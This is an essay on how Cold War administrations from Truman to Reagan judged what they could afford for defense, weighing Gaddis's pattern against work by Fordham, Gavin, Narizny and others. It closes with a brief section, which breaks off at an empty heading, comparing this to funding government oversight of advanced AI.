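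The administration's belief that the country could pay for flexible response came from Kennedy's economic advisers. Like Keyserling, they thought the economy was producing less than it could, and they had better grounds than he did in late 1950 because unemployment was near 7 percent in early 1961. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Budget and Fiscal Policy*, Kennedy (1961) said that the nation could afford to do what was necessary up to the limit of its economic capacity, "a limit we have not even approached for several years." He still promised to balance the budget over the business cycle, with an exception for threats to national security.

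This expansion was far smaller than Truman's. Defense spending rose by about 19 percent in four years, whereas it had nearly quadrupled between 1950 and 1953. The economy grew faster than the defense budget, so defense's share of output fell slightly. In January 1965 Johnson rejected predetermined budget ceilings, as Kennedy had, but he made no allowance for a large war and forecast that defense spending would fall slightly in each of the next two budgets.

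### How little changed in Europe

The historian Francis Gavin argues that flexible response was mostly rhetoric in Western Europe, where a major war was most likely. He makes this case in *The Myth of Flexible Response* (2001) and in a 2012 book discussed in *H-Diplo Roundtable Review* (Hymans, Long and colleagues, 2013). A serious conventional defense of the region required large American forces, which spent dollars abroad. Foreign governments could exchange those dollars for American gold, and Kennedy worried about the loss. According to Gavin, the Kennedy administration never committed itself to such a defense and, like Eisenhower, relied on using nuclear weapons first if the Soviets attacked, including against the Soviet nuclear force.

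The gold problem also limited spending on troops abroad, even though the Kennedy administration had renounced ceilings on its total budget. Kennedy's advisers could argue that idle American factories made a larger defense budget affordable, but those factories did not supply the German marks and other foreign currency needed to keep soldiers overseas. *When Military Problems Become Economic Problems* finds that military bases overseas, not trade, drove the payments deficit, and that McNamara, the secretary of defense, therefore concentrated on bringing troops home.

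Officials did not fully agree on the doctrine either. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* describes a draft policy paper that some White House and State Department officials wanted to move further toward conventional defense. Discussion stopped after McNamara reportedly decided that a finished paper was not worth six to eight weeks of argument inside the Pentagon.

In *The Great Strategy Debate*, Kugler (1991) takes the change in Europe more seriously, treating the United States as the main advocate of a NATO strategy with stronger conventional defenses. The allies formally adopted flexible response around the end of 1967. But they left open how long they would fight before using nuclear weapons, and in the same year Washington arranged to withdraw about 35,000 troops from Germany. This supports Gavin on Europe. Elsewhere, the increase in divisions, aircraft and Special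 Forces was real, and most of these forces were soon fighting in Vietnam.

### How Hanoi set the level of effort in Vietnam

When Eisenhower left office, fewer than 1,000 American military advisers were helping South Vietnam fight a communist insurgency that North Vietnam directed and supplied. Kennedy raised the number to about 16,000. In October 1963 his administration still hoped to complete most of the American military task by the end of 1965. But the South Vietnamese government was already losing ground, and by early 1965 it was close to collapse.

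Johnson would not withdraw from Vietnam, but he also would not invade the North, because China might intervene as it had in Korea. He chose to raise the pressure gradually until the North gave up, an approach that drew on theories of limited war that strategists had developed after Korea. Skynner (1989), in *The Concept of Limited War in American Strategy*, finds an early version of these theories in NSC-68, which called for means "proportioned to the extent of the mischief." This rule kept the war from spreading, but it let the adversary determine how much force the United States would need.

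In March 1965 the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam to persuade it to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The bombers needed secure airfields, so 3,500 marines landed to guard the one at Da Nang. Hanoi kept up its support and sent more of its own regular troops south. American troops could not defeat them by guarding airfields, so Johnson allowed them to go out and fight. In July he announced an increase to 125,000 men, and by December there were 184,000.

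| Year | American troops in South Vietnam, end of year | American deaths during the year | Rise in consumer prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1964 | 23,000 | 216 | 1.3% |
| 1965 | 184,000 | 1,928 | 1.6% |
| 1966 | 385,000 | 6,350 | 2.9% |
| 1967 | 486,000 | 11,363 | 3.1% |
| 1968 | 536,000 | 16,899 | 4.2% |
| 1969 | 475,000 | 11,780 | 5.5% |
| 1970 | 335,000 | 6,173 | 5.7% |
| 1971 | 157,000 | 2,414 | 4.4% |
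| 1972 | 24,000 | 759 | 3.2% |

The American command hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them, but about 200,000 North Vietnamese reached military age each year. Hanoi could also lower its losses by fighting less. According to a survey of official opinion that Nixon's staff compiled in early 1969, the communists chose the time and place of about three quarters of the battles. Fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small patrols and operations by American and allied forces over two years had found the enemy. When losses rose too high, communist units could retreat into Laos, Cambodia or the countryside and come back later.

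Bombing did not solve the problem, because the North had little industry to destroy, and the Soviet Union and China replaced much of what it lost. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the United States spent $6.60 for every dollar of damage it did to the North in 1965, and $9.60 in 1966. In April 1967 Johnson asked his commander, William Westmoreland, whether the enemy could add divisions whenever the Americans did, and where it would end.

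Hanoi controlled the pace of the war but still suffered far heavier losses than the United States. The Vietnamese government later put communist military deaths at 1.1 million, while about 58,000 Americans died. Hanoi's leaders accepted these losses because they were fighting for their own country. In his January 1967 *State of the Union Address* (Johnson, 1967), Johnson asked whether Americans had the staying power for a very costly war with a limited objective.

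In late January 1968 communist forces attacked more than a hundred cities and towns across South Vietnam. They suffered heavy losses, but the Joint Chiefs then forwarded a request for 206,000 more American troops. To send them, Johnson would have had to call up large numbers of reserves. The Army had only one division at home fully ready to fight, and one of its brigades was already on its way to Vietnam. Johnson refused most of the request, and on March 31 he limited the bombing, proposed talks and announced that he would not run again.

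### Paying for the war

By Pentagon estimates, the war cost about $6 billion in fiscal 1966, $20 billion in 1967 and $27 billion in 1968. Planners had budgeted for about half the actual 1967 cost because they had to assume the fighting would end by that June. The total through 1975 was about $111 billion.

Johnson was also paying for the Great Society, his health, education and antipoverty programs. NZPA-Reuter's *Great Society and Vietnam* reported in January 1966 that he had pledged to fight on with a record budget of $112.8 billion and no general tax increase. Unemployment fell below 4 percent that year, so the government could no longer count on idle workers and factories to supply the war. Johnson asked for a temporary income tax surcharge in 1967, but Congress did not pass it until June 1968, after the deficit had reached $25 billion. By then people expected prices to keep rising, and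 inflation continued through the mild recession of 1970.

Defense took a much smaller share of output in 1968 than in 1953, so the country had enough productive capacity, but it ran short of tax revenue. Truman had asked for higher taxes within weeks of the invasion of South Korea. Johnson's means were expandable in the economists' sense, but he waited until the Vietnam War was nearly two years old to ask for higher taxes because he feared that Congress would respond by cutting the Great Society.

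### Whether flexible response caused the war

Gaddis, in the Hoover Institution essay, calls Vietnam the "proving ground" for flexible response. The reference entry *Flexible Response* cites two strategists who also criticized the doctrine. Bernard Brodie thought it may have helped lead the United States into the war, and Colin Gray thought such ideas tended to blind officials to non-military options.

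But the war had other causes. Johnson told Congress in 1967 that Americans were in Vietnam because the SEATO treaty committed them to act (Johnson, 1967). Eisenhower's administration, which thought its means were limited, had signed that treaty in 1954 while it was cutting the Army. A later administration that thought its means could grow had to decide whether to keep the promise.

Concern for credibility had spread well beyond that treaty. In a preface to an official history, the Joint History Office (2011) describes a belief among policymakers in the early 1960s that "failure anywhere would have repercussions everywhere." In March 1965 John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, privately weighted the American aims in Vietnam as 70 percent avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent giving its people a better life.

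Domestic politics also influenced Johnson, who remembered how Republicans had attacked Truman over China and expected similar attacks if Saigon fell. In *Dereliction of Duty*, McMaster blames domestic politics for the strategy of graduated pressure. On this view, Johnson escalated slowly and hid how much he was doing because a sudden large war would have endangered his program in Congress. His reluctance to raise taxes or call up reserves fits this account.

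These objections weaken Gaddis's account of why the United States went to war. If belief in expandable means had been the main cause, Johnson should have been more willing to expand them. The larger military forces still mattered because they removed an obstacle to intervention. In 1954 Ridgway's staff had estimated that a war in Indochina would take at least seven divisions, and Eisenhower was cutting the Army. In 1965 Johnson had 16 ready divisions and the aircraft to move them. Gaddis's account of how Hanoi controlled the war after 1965 does not depend on why the United States entered it.

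### Nixon's smaller plans

Nixon took office in January 1969 with more than half a million American troops in Vietnam. Under Kennedy and Johnson, the Pentagon had in principle planned for two and a half wars at once: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia, and a smaller emergency elsewhere. In October 1969 Nixon reduced this to one and a half. The United States would prepare conventional forces for one smaller emergency and a major attack in either Europe or Asia, but not both at once.

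Nixon told Congress in February 1970 that the forces for two and a half wars had never existed, so the new standard partly reflected what the old forces could do. It also rested on a judgment that a joint Soviet and Chinese attack had become hard to imagine after the two countries' troops fought on their border in March 1969. Their conflict bore out Kennan's old prediction that independent communist states would quarrel with Moscow.

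Nixon announced the second part of the policy, soon called the Nixon Doctrine, to reporters on Guam in July 1969 and refined it that November. The United States would keep its treaty commitments. It would provide a shield if a nuclear power threatened an ally or a country whose survival it considered vital. In other cases it would supply weapons and money, but the threatened country would have the primary responsibility for providing soldiers. In Vietnam this meant training and arming the South Vietnamese while American troops withdrew.

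The opening to China removed much of the remaining need for a large army in Asia. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. In a joint statement with China, the United States accepted the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan as an ultimate objective. Preparing for war with China had been one of the most expensive American commitments in Asia, and Nixon reduced it mainly through diplomacy.

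Nixon pursued détente, a relaxation of tension with Moscow, offering arms agreements and trade in return for restraint. The reviewers in Hymans and colleagues' roundtable report Gavin's finding that Nixon and Kissinger regretted losing American nuclear superiority. They negotiated limits because the United States was not financially or politically prepared to win it back. A 1972 treaty also restricted missile defenses, which the Gaither panel had wanted to build as soon as possible.

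Some critics wanted to save money without such changes. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Record in 1970, former Pentagon officials Paul Warnke and Leslie Gelb argued that flexible response was still the least risky defense policy. They proposed cutting expensive frills and questionable weapons while protecting conventional forces.

Nixon cut conventional forces. The number of people on active duty fell from 3.55 million in mid-1968 to 2.32 million in mid-1972, and the Army went from 19 divisions to 13. Both ended well below their 1964 levels, so the end of the war does not fully explain the cuts. There were also fewer people on active duty than when Eisenhower left office in 1961. Defense spending fell from about 9 percent of output in fiscal 1968 to about 6.5 percent in 1972, and its share kept falling.

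### What Nixon gave up, and what it cost

Nixon's reductions are the clearest case in the Cold War of a president deliberately trimming commitments along with forces. He changed the planning standard, announced a rule for what allies could expect, and then reduced the forces to match. Truman had let the commitment to China shrink in 1949, but largely because the Nationalists were losing.

Nixon's doctrine explicitly kept every treaty, so he mostly changed the form of American help. He took one of the two American divisions out of South Korea in 1971, about 20,000 men, but the United States was still bound to defend the country. He resisted any cuts in Europe. When Senator Mike Mansfield tried to halve the American force there in 1971, the administration lobbied hard against the proposal and the Senate voted it down. Like Eisenhower, Nixon expected allied soldiers to do much of the work that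 American soldiers had done. Taiwan and South Vietnam, however, each ended up with a weaker American promise than before.

South Vietnam suffered most from Nixon's reduction of commitments. More than 21,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese died there after the start of 1969, while Nixon withdrew troops slowly enough to avoid the appearance of defeat. He also extended the ground war into Cambodia. The South Vietnamese army held off a major invasion in 1972 with heavy American air support. In 1975, without that support and with much less American aid, it collapsed in less than two months.

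South Korea responded to Nixon's reduction of commitments by starting a secret nuclear weapons program in the early 1970s, and Washington had to press it hard to stop. In 1971 Nixon stood by Pakistan's military government, which was carrying messages to Beijing for him, while its army killed hundreds of thousands of people in what became Bangladesh.

Iran fitted the doctrine better than any other ally because it had oil money, a large army and a ruler eager to police the Persian Gulf. In May 1972 Nixon agreed to sell the shah almost any conventional weapon he wanted, and Iran ordered billions of dollars' worth. The revolution of 1979 overthrew the shah and left the weapons with a hostile government. Within a year Carter pledged that the United States would defend the Gulf itself, and the Pentagon began building a force to do it.

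## Why governments switched, and whether the pattern holds

Carter's pledge to defend the Persian Gulf reversed part of Nixon's retrenchment within a decade, which broadly fits Gaddis's pattern. The pattern explains less well why a government changes its mind about what it can afford. Historians have debated that question mostly by studying 1950, because the move from Truman's budget ceiling to NSC-68 happened under one president, within about a year, and is well documented.

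### The shocks of 1949

The usual explanation is that events abroad forced the change. Samuel Wells, in a 1979 article that Fordham quotes, wrote that the events of autumn 1949 "struck the United States like a series of hammer blows," above all the Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) gives a similar account but pays more attention to Western Europe's shortage of dollars. In both versions, the shocks led officials to write NSC-68, Truman's dislike of deficits held it up, and the Korean War released the money. In a later book, *Fearing the Worst*, Wells emphasizes the war itself, arguing that decisions in its first six months, when American leaders feared that Stalin was ready to start a third world war, drove both superpowers to arm faster.

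Fordham tested the usual explanation by process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision step by step to see whether the supposed cause came first and changed anyone's mind. The order of events fits that explanation poorly.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 1, 1949 | Truman presents to the cabinet a plan by Frank Pace, his budget director, to cut planned military spending from $15 billion to $13 billion |
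| September 23 | Truman announces the Soviet atomic test |
| September 30 | Truman approves the cuts |
| November | Edwin Nourse resigns from the Council of Economic Advisers |
| January 1950 | Nitze replaces Kennan; Truman sends Congress a budget with nearly all of Pace's cuts, then orders a review of strategy |
| March 26 | Truman sees NSC-68 in draft and agrees to move Pace to another post |
| April 7 | The finished paper goes to the White House |
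| June 25 (June 24 in Washington) | North Korea invades the South |

Pace had proposed his cut before the Soviet test. Truman could have dropped it when he learned of the test, but he approved it a week after announcing the test to the public. The autumn's events also surprised few officials. The Central Intelligence Agency had warned in July 1948 that the Chinese government could collapse at any time. In October 1949 a secret State Department review reported no sign that the bomb had changed Soviet foreign policy, and someone underlined the passage in red in Truman's copy.

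The officials who wanted more spending had wanted it before the shocks. Nitze began to worry in the spring of 1949, when he worked with European planners who estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid. Keyserling told Truman in August that the economy could support a larger effort.

Fordham's chronology is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shocks changed minds at once, but it leaves more room for a slower effect. Truman ordered the review that produced NSC-68 in light of the Soviet bomb, so the test was at least the occasion for the paper. Fordham rightly warns that historians can rescue almost any theory by invoking a delay whenever the dates don't fit. Still, four months is not a long time for a government to take to order a review of strategy after a shock.

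### The change of advisers

Fordham attributes the switch to a change in Truman's advisers. In September 1949, officials who favored a small military budget ran the Defense Department, the Bureau of the Budget, the Council of Economic Advisers and the State Department's planning staff. By April 1950, only Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, was still in his job, and Acheson had outmaneuvered him.

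Nourse left because of his dispute with Keyserling, who took over as acting chairman. Kennan had argued that two or three Marine divisions would cover the military side of containment, and Acheson replaced him with Nitze, who wanted far more. Kennan was touring South America when NSC-68 went to the White House. James Webb, Acheson's deputy, flew to Florida to show the draft to Truman, who was on vacation, and while there suggested Pace for secretary of the Army. Pace's successor at the budget bureau stayed out of the argument.

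NSC-68's supporters also recruited Charles Murphy, the president's special counsel, who was so impressed by the paper that he stayed home for a day to study it. He later recalled that when colleagues asked how much the country could afford, Keyserling usually answered, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet."

Fordham acknowledges that the supporters did not arrange all of these departures. The new appointments may also have been partly a result of the switch rather than a cause of it. Truman agreed to move Pace after seeing NSC-68, and a president who was already changing his mind would have had reason to move a budget director who had not changed his.

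Fordham uses the Democratic coalition to explain why Truman followed advisers he could have dismissed. Bankers and businessmen with interests abroad, such as Averell Harriman and Robert Lovett, supported rearmament, and if Truman had refused it, they might have backed a Republican who shared their views in 1952. This is plausible, but Fordham infers it from Truman's political position rather than from anything Truman said or wrote. Fordham has much better evidence about the advisers. Matray (2012) reviews another economic explanation, in which the historian Curt Cardwell argues that the real purpose of NSC-68 was to preserve the free enterprise system in the United States.

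### Whether Truman would have rearmed without Korea

Wells and Leffler thought that Truman would not have approved a large increase without the war. Fordham finds that Truman had decided on some increase by late spring. Murphy was preparing a major presidential speech based on NSC-68 and hoped to have cost estimates for it by early June. On June 8 Truman welcomed a proposal to bring Harriman into the White House, partly to coordinate NSC-68's "implementation," and Harriman started on June 16. Johnson privately admitted to Defense Department officials that he had agreed with Truman to stop pushing for smaller budgets.

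Truman also seemed ready to give up parts of his domestic program. In November 1949 a White House aide's list of the most important bills included national health insurance, new farm subsidies and the repeal of a law that restricted unions. Congress had still not passed any of them by the end of May, but none was on Truman's list of urgent legislation.

Truman's public statements suggest the opposite. On May 4 a reporter asked him whether he planned a greatly increased defense budget. He answered that it "will be smaller than it is this year" and that the government was not alarmed (Truman Library, *The President's News Conference*, 1950). When another reporter asked on May 25 whether he still thought so, he declined to answer until all the figures were in. He added that the budget had a ceiling, which he refused to disclose (Truman Library, 1950).

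Truman may have been hiding his plans on May 4, since he had insisted on keeping the defense program secret. The change in his answers fits Fordham's account that he was moving toward rearmament. But a president who intended to triple the budget would hardly have needed a ceiling, and on May 23 he had told budget officials that the program was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think." Fordham's evidence supports the view that Truman had decided to ask for more money but had not settled on an amount.

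Congress was a larger obstacle, since most members wanted further cuts. Arthur Vandenberg, who had organized Republican support for Truman's foreign policy in the Senate, was at home in Michigan with cancer. Truman and Acheson arranged to consult five senior Republican senators, then abandoned the plan because the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee objected to being bypassed. The State Department invited Republicans to informal evening gatherings, but many conservatives, who were accusing the department of harboring communists, stayed away.

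Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether Congress would have paid for rearmament without the Korean War. It seems unlikely that Congress would have funded anything near the eventual scale. Buck, who studies Congress, finds that opposition to foreign intervention remained strong on the Republican right throughout the early Cold War. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (1980) reports that the proportion of Americans who wanted less defense spending rose in the late 1940s and fell only with the war. The new advisers probably explain why Truman was willing to ask for an increase in 1950, and the war probably explains its size.

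### Party coalitions and the later switches

Fordham's argument about coalitions better fits the switches that came with elections. *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither* (Narizny 2003) offers a general theory based on class interests. Rearmament usually requires higher progressive taxes and more government control of the economy, both of which hurt the rich most. When a threat grows sharply, a conservative government should therefore look for substitutes, such as alliances or concessions to the enemy, while a left-wing government should be more willing to arm.

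Narizny examined eight periods of growing danger in Britain, France and the United States between 1895 and 1986. In seven of them, left-wing governments did more to strengthen the armed forces. For one of the eight, the United States from 1948 to 1960, his theory fits Eisenhower fairly well. Eisenhower's Treasury feared taxes and controls, and he relied on new alliances and other countries' soldiers. But the theory cannot explain why Truman cut the military budget in 1949 and more than tripled it a year later, since his party and its voters had not changed.

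The last of the eight periods, from 1979 to 1986, looks difficult for Narizny's theory because Reagan, a conservative, outspent Carter. But Reagan borrowed much of the money and cut income tax rates, so his wealthier supporters did not have to pay for the buildup in the way the theory assumes.

Fordham returned to the parties in *Domestic politics, international pressure, and the allocation of American cold war military spending* (2002), which examines how Cold War presidents divided the defense budget. Republicans directed money toward strategic forces (long-range nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles that carry them), while Democrats favored conventional forces. Soviet nuclear gains influenced what Democrats spent on strategic forces but had little or no effect on what Republicans spent. This party difference is close to Gaddis's distinction, since a government that wants to answer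 every challenge in kind needs conventional forces, and nuclear forces are the main substitute for them. The findings also suggest that neither party was simply reacting to the Soviet Union.

The parties' views on the total budget were less stable. According to Fordham's *The Evolution of Republican and Democratic Positions on Cold War Military Spending* (2007), Democrats generally supported larger military budgets early in the Cold War and Republicans criticized them, but after the mid-1960s Republicans more often wanted increases and Democrats increasingly opposed them.

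Republican ideas about deficits changed too. Nivola (2016), in *This Too Shall Pass*, notes that Eisenhower balanced the budget in three of his eight years, and that by 1972 Nixon was calling himself a Keynesian. By the time Reagan ran for president, a Republican could promise both lower taxes and a larger military. The party in power therefore helps predict which forces a president would buy, but its usual position on how much to spend varied by decade.

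*Politics and strategy* (Trubowitz, 2011) combines the explanations. Trubowitz argues that a president's strategy depends as much on his ability to govern at home as on the country's security, and that differences in party politics and international power together explain why some presidents were much more ambitious abroad than others. His detailed cases mostly come from before or after the Cold War, so they support the general idea better than any particular claim about containment. But the combination fits the Cold War record, as a rough list of the occasions for a switch shows.

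| Occasion | New shock abroad | New party in the White House | Change in policy on means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 1949 | Soviet bomb, communist victory in China | No | None at first |
| Summer 1950 | Korean War | No | Very large expansion |
| 1953 | None comparable | Yes | Spending limit |
| Autumn 1957 | Sputnik | No | Slight increase |
| 1961 | None comparable | Yes | Expansion |
| 1969 | None comparable | Yes | Reduction |
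| 1977 | None comparable | Yes | No clear change |
| 1979 | Iranian revolution, Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | No | Increase begins |
| 1981 | None comparable | Yes | Larger expansion |

Sitting presidents faced four sets of shocks. They made a very large change after one set, a moderate change after another, and little or no change after the other two. When a new party took office, a clear change followed four times out of five. Carter was the exception, though he had begun to raise spending before he left office.

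This comparison makes elections look more independent of events than they were, because Korea, Sputnik and Vietnam each helped the opposition win the White House. Often a shock damaged the sitting president without changing his mind, and voters then chose someone who had already reached a different conclusion. In 1950 the change of advisers helped shift policy, as elections did later.

### Aims that both parties shared

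Another criticism of Gaddis is that these switches were small compared with what stayed the same. Friedman (2024) argues that Truman and Eisenhower shared four principles: keeping enough military power to prevent any rival from dominating the world's vital economic regions, defending allies against attack by other states, building up trade, and working through international institutions. Both concentrated on the industrial democracies and were careful elsewhere. Truman did not send troops to save Chiang, and Eisenhower gave South Vietnam only a relatively small amount of noncombat aid.

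Friedman finds from opinion surveys, votes in Congress and party platforms that most Democrats and Republicans still support these principles. In his account, American policy kept its core rather than swinging back and forth, and it added new aims from the 1960s on, whichever party was in power: more aid to poor countries under Kennedy, a large war in Vietnam under Johnson, cooperation with Moscow under Nixon, human rights under Carter, and an attempt to push back Soviet influence under Reagan.

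If that is right, interests broadened even under Nixon, who thought American means were limited, and Gaddis's link between means and interests is doubtful. But Friedman counts détente as an addition to the agenda because it was a new goal. Détente was also a way to reduce the number of soldiers the United States needed, and the opening to China allowed Nixon to drop one war from the Pentagon's plans. A government can take on a new diplomatic aim while reducing what it has promised to fight for.

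The National Interest traces the continuity to officials' agreement that they would neither attack the Soviet Union nor retreat into isolation. Containment was the obvious course between the two, but it was so broad that it was "barely a guide at all" when a president had to make a decision. On this view, Dulles was applying containment as he understood it, and Eisenhower's personal caution did more than Kennan's theory to determine how the Cold War went. This describes the aim reasonably well, but a consensus loose enough to include both Kennan and Dulles leaves governments plenty of room to disagree about means, and the alternation Gaddis found was in means.

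Budgets are stronger evidence against the pattern. After the Korean buildup, defense's share of national output fell under Eisenhower, slipped further in the first years of flexible response, rose somewhat for Vietnam, then dropped well below its 1960 level under Nixon and Ford. This looks more like a long decline interrupted by Vietnam than an alternation between two policies. Gavin found that flexible response changed little even in Europe, where it was supposed to matter most.

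The alternation is easier to see in the kinds of forces that presidents funded. Under Eisenhower, the Army lost a third of its soldiers while the Air Force grew. Kennedy rebuilt the Army's combat divisions, and Nixon cut them again. Fordham's finding about the parties suggests that these shifts were not just coincidence. The administrations' policies therefore did differ, but considerably less than their speeches did.

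In the Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis accepts much of the case for continuity. He wrote his book in the late 1970s and early 1980s, after the disaster of Vietnam and as détente was breaking down. The winners of the 1976 and 1980 elections had both strongly attacked their predecessors' policies, and it was still possible to think that the Soviet Union might prevail. Disarray seemed to him the main theme, and he now thinks that impression led him to see more discontinuity than there was. Despite their quarrels, both parties wanted to persuade Soviet leaders to change their view of the world, and neither wanted war or appeasement.

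Gaddis also thinks he underrated alliances. The United States became enormously powerful after 1945 but met surprisingly little resistance from other countries. He thinks this was partly because the Soviet alternative was unattractive, and partly because American leaders habitually defined their interests together with those of their allies, as they did in the Marshall Plan and in rebuilding Germany and Japan.

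This correction matters because allies can add means as well as commitments. A treaty widens the gap between the two only if the ally needs more defending than it can contribute. West Germany was a commitment in 1950 but had twelve divisions of its own by the mid-1960s. Eisenhower and Nixon both bet that allies would eventually add more strength than they used up. This worked well in Western Europe and Japan, and very badly in South Vietnam and Iran.

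### Reagan

In Gaddis's pattern, governments that believe their means can grow also adopt a policy of meeting challenges where they occur. Reagan held this belief but did not follow the policy. The figures below are rounded from official federal series.

| | 1980 | 1986 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense spending, fiscal year | $134 billion | $273 billion |
| Share of national output | 4.8% | 6.0% |
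| People on active duty | 2.05 million | 2.17 million |
| Army personnel | 777,000 | 781,000 |
| Federal deficit, fiscal year | $74 billion | $221 billion |

Under Reagan, defense spending rose by about 40 percent after inflation, but the Army barely grew. Truman, by contrast, had more than doubled the number of people in uniform, and Kennedy had added divisions for limited wars. Reagan put much of the new money into equipment and research, including ships for a 600-ship navy, new bombers and missiles, and work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against nuclear missiles that he announced in 1983.

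Reagan was also selective about where to compete. The United States supplied weapons and money to rebels fighting Soviet-backed governments in Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Angola. In Afghanistan, Moscow had an army in a long guerrilla war, as Johnson had in Vietnam, and Washington could add to Soviet losses without sending troops. Roughly 15,000 Soviet soldiers and far more Afghans died. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in 1981, Reagan responded with economic sanctions. He invaded Grenada, a small Caribbean island whose government he could overthrow in days. He withdrew the Marines from Lebanon within months of a truck bombing that killed 241 American servicemen there in October 1983.

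In November 1984 Caspar Weinberger, his secretary of defense, drew from such cases the general rule that the United States should send troops into combat only for vital interests, with clear objectives and the intention of winning. Gaddis associated this kind of ranking of interests with limited means, but Weinberger was asking Congress for record budgets.

Reagan's confidence came from comparing the two economies. He told a group of newspaper editors in 1981 that the Soviet Union could not keep up in an arms race because it had already squeezed its people's living standards to pay for weapons. Johnson had similarly assumed that North Vietnam's means could not grow, and he was wrong. Reagan judged his opponent better, and he chose to compete in expensive technology, where American wealth mattered more than it had in a war over South Vietnamese villages.

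Reagan's means were also limited, though he could borrow money more easily than he could get approval from Congress. The federal debt held by the public nearly tripled in eight years, but Congress stopped the growth of new military funding after fiscal 1985 and restricted aid to the Nicaraguan rebels. White House officials evaded the restriction by secretly funding the rebels with profits from arms sales to Iran, and the resulting scandal nearly crippled the administration.

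Scholars dispute how unusual Reagan was. *On the domestic political-economic sources of American military spending* models defense budgets from 1953 to 1986 as a product of domestic politics, with presidents using them partly to steady the economy and win votes. It concludes that Reagan's defense policies were not revolutionary. Two facts support this view: Carter had started the buildup, and even at its height defense took a smaller share of output than in any year from 1951 to 1972. But these facts concern how much Reagan spent, and Gaddis calls him an anomaly for combining higher spending with a free choice of where to compete.

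Friedman and Gaddis also disagree about Reagan's aim. Friedman describes him as rejecting traditional containment to roll back Soviet influence. Gaddis doubts that Reagan ever meant to destroy the Soviet Union and thinks he wanted it to evolve. Reagan's secret directive on Soviet policy of January 1983 supports parts of both accounts. It called for reversing Soviet expansion over time, encouraging gradual change inside the Soviet system, and negotiating. Kennan had hoped for the same internal change in 1947, though much of what Reagan did in his first term appalled him.

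Gaddis writes that no president has a better claim than Reagan to have achieved containment's original purpose. He credits both Reagan's strategy and luck, and says he cannot tell in what proportion. Reagan was lucky that Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and decided that the Soviet Union needed to reform more than it needed to compete. American intelligence did not detect the surge in Soviet military spending that one would expect if Reagan's buildup had forced Moscow into a ruinous arms race. Reagan's willingness to negotiate with Gorbachev probably mattered more to the outcome than the buildup did, though the buildup may have helped him win support at home for the negotiations.

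### How much the classification can prove

Gaddis answers the Reagan problem by limiting his claim. He says the distinction "was never a theory of grand strategy", only a generalization about a particular set of administrations, from which Reagan departed. He thinks the book holds up reasonably well as a history. But a generalization that covers only the cases it came from cannot predict the next one or explain why the earlier ones turned out as they did. Gaddis could have used Reagan to test the argument in the 2005 edition, but a reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly found its treatment of Carter, and to some extent of Reagan, thin beside the earlier chapters.

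Part of the alternation comes from the way Gaddis groups administrations. He treats Kennedy and Johnson as having one strategy, and Nixon and Ford as having another. With only two types of strategy, merging neighboring administrations of the same type always produces a list that alternates, so the sequence is weak evidence of a cycle. Unlike the alternation, Gaddis's claim that a government's belief about means goes together with its form of response could have turned out false.

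All five of his original strategies fit that claim, but five is a small sample. Two of the five administrations believed that means could grow. If the two "symmetrical" labels were assigned at random, both would land on those two administrations one time in ten. Reagan's administration also believed that means could grow, but it responded asymmetrically. With six cases, both labels would land among the three believers in growth one time in five by chance. Even these odds make the evidence for Gaddis's claim look stronger than it is, because he assigned the labels himself, knowing the outcomes, and because each administration was partly reacting to the last.

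Each administration's internal documents are better evidence than the count. In October 1953 Eisenhower's advisers argued about money first, and the planners then designed forces to fit the expected revenue. In 1961 Kennedy rejected budget ceilings and said the economy had spare capacity, then ordered more forces for limited war. Both records show that beliefs about means affected the choice of forces, as Gaddis said.

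The same records give less support to his claim that limited means make a government narrow its interests. Kennan did rank interests, and Nixon reduced American commitments in Asia, which both fit the claim. *Reflections on Melvyn Leffler’s Long Career* attributes a similar view to Leffler, that periods of austerity have produced the clearest thinking about American priorities. But Eisenhower's list of places worth a war grew while his Army shrank, and his austerity mostly produced a cheaper way to keep the same commitments.

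## Funding AI oversight or narrowing its aims

Several governments have promised to check the most advanced AI systems for serious dangers, but the offices responsible are small. AI oversight means the testing, monitoring and regulation of advanced AI by public bodies and by auditors acting under law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of the testing and has about $15 million to spend in 2026. A government in this position can fund the work properly, promise less, or look for a cheaper substitute.

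### What AI writers have taken from containment

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, borrowed the word "containment" from Kennan. In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) called for an effort on the scale of the early Cold War. He admired the breadth of Kennan's approach, which he described as combining hard power with economic and cultural pressure, and wanted AI policy to be as broad, with treaties, licensing, technical safety work and changes in how companies behave. He said the likeness ended there, because he was seeking a balance of power "between humans and their tools" and was not opposing a rival state like the Soviet Union. He also expected AI to spread everywhere, as printing presses and engines had, so by containment he meant keeping control of the technology as it spreads.

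Suleyman took less from the part of Kennan's strategy meant to make it affordable. He calls regulation, better technical safety, new forms of ownership and new kinds of accountability all necessary, and does not say which a government should drop if it runs short of money or skill. In that respect his essay is closer to NSC-68 than to Kennan's ranking of industrial centers. Unlike Kennan's strategy, it also has no end point, since Suleyman describes containment only as a first step.

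Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, see a similar gap in American policy. They argue that officials plan for keeping ahead in the technology but pay little attention to a comprehensive national strategy for the changes it will bring. Their RAND report sets out six archetypal strategies and some "no-regret" steps that could serve as a foundation. This matters for oversight because an agency told only to make AI safe has no basis for deciding which tests to skip. Suleyman does not discuss NSC-68 or the New Look, and extending their dispute over means to AI oversight is an inference.

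### A federal regulator and its budget

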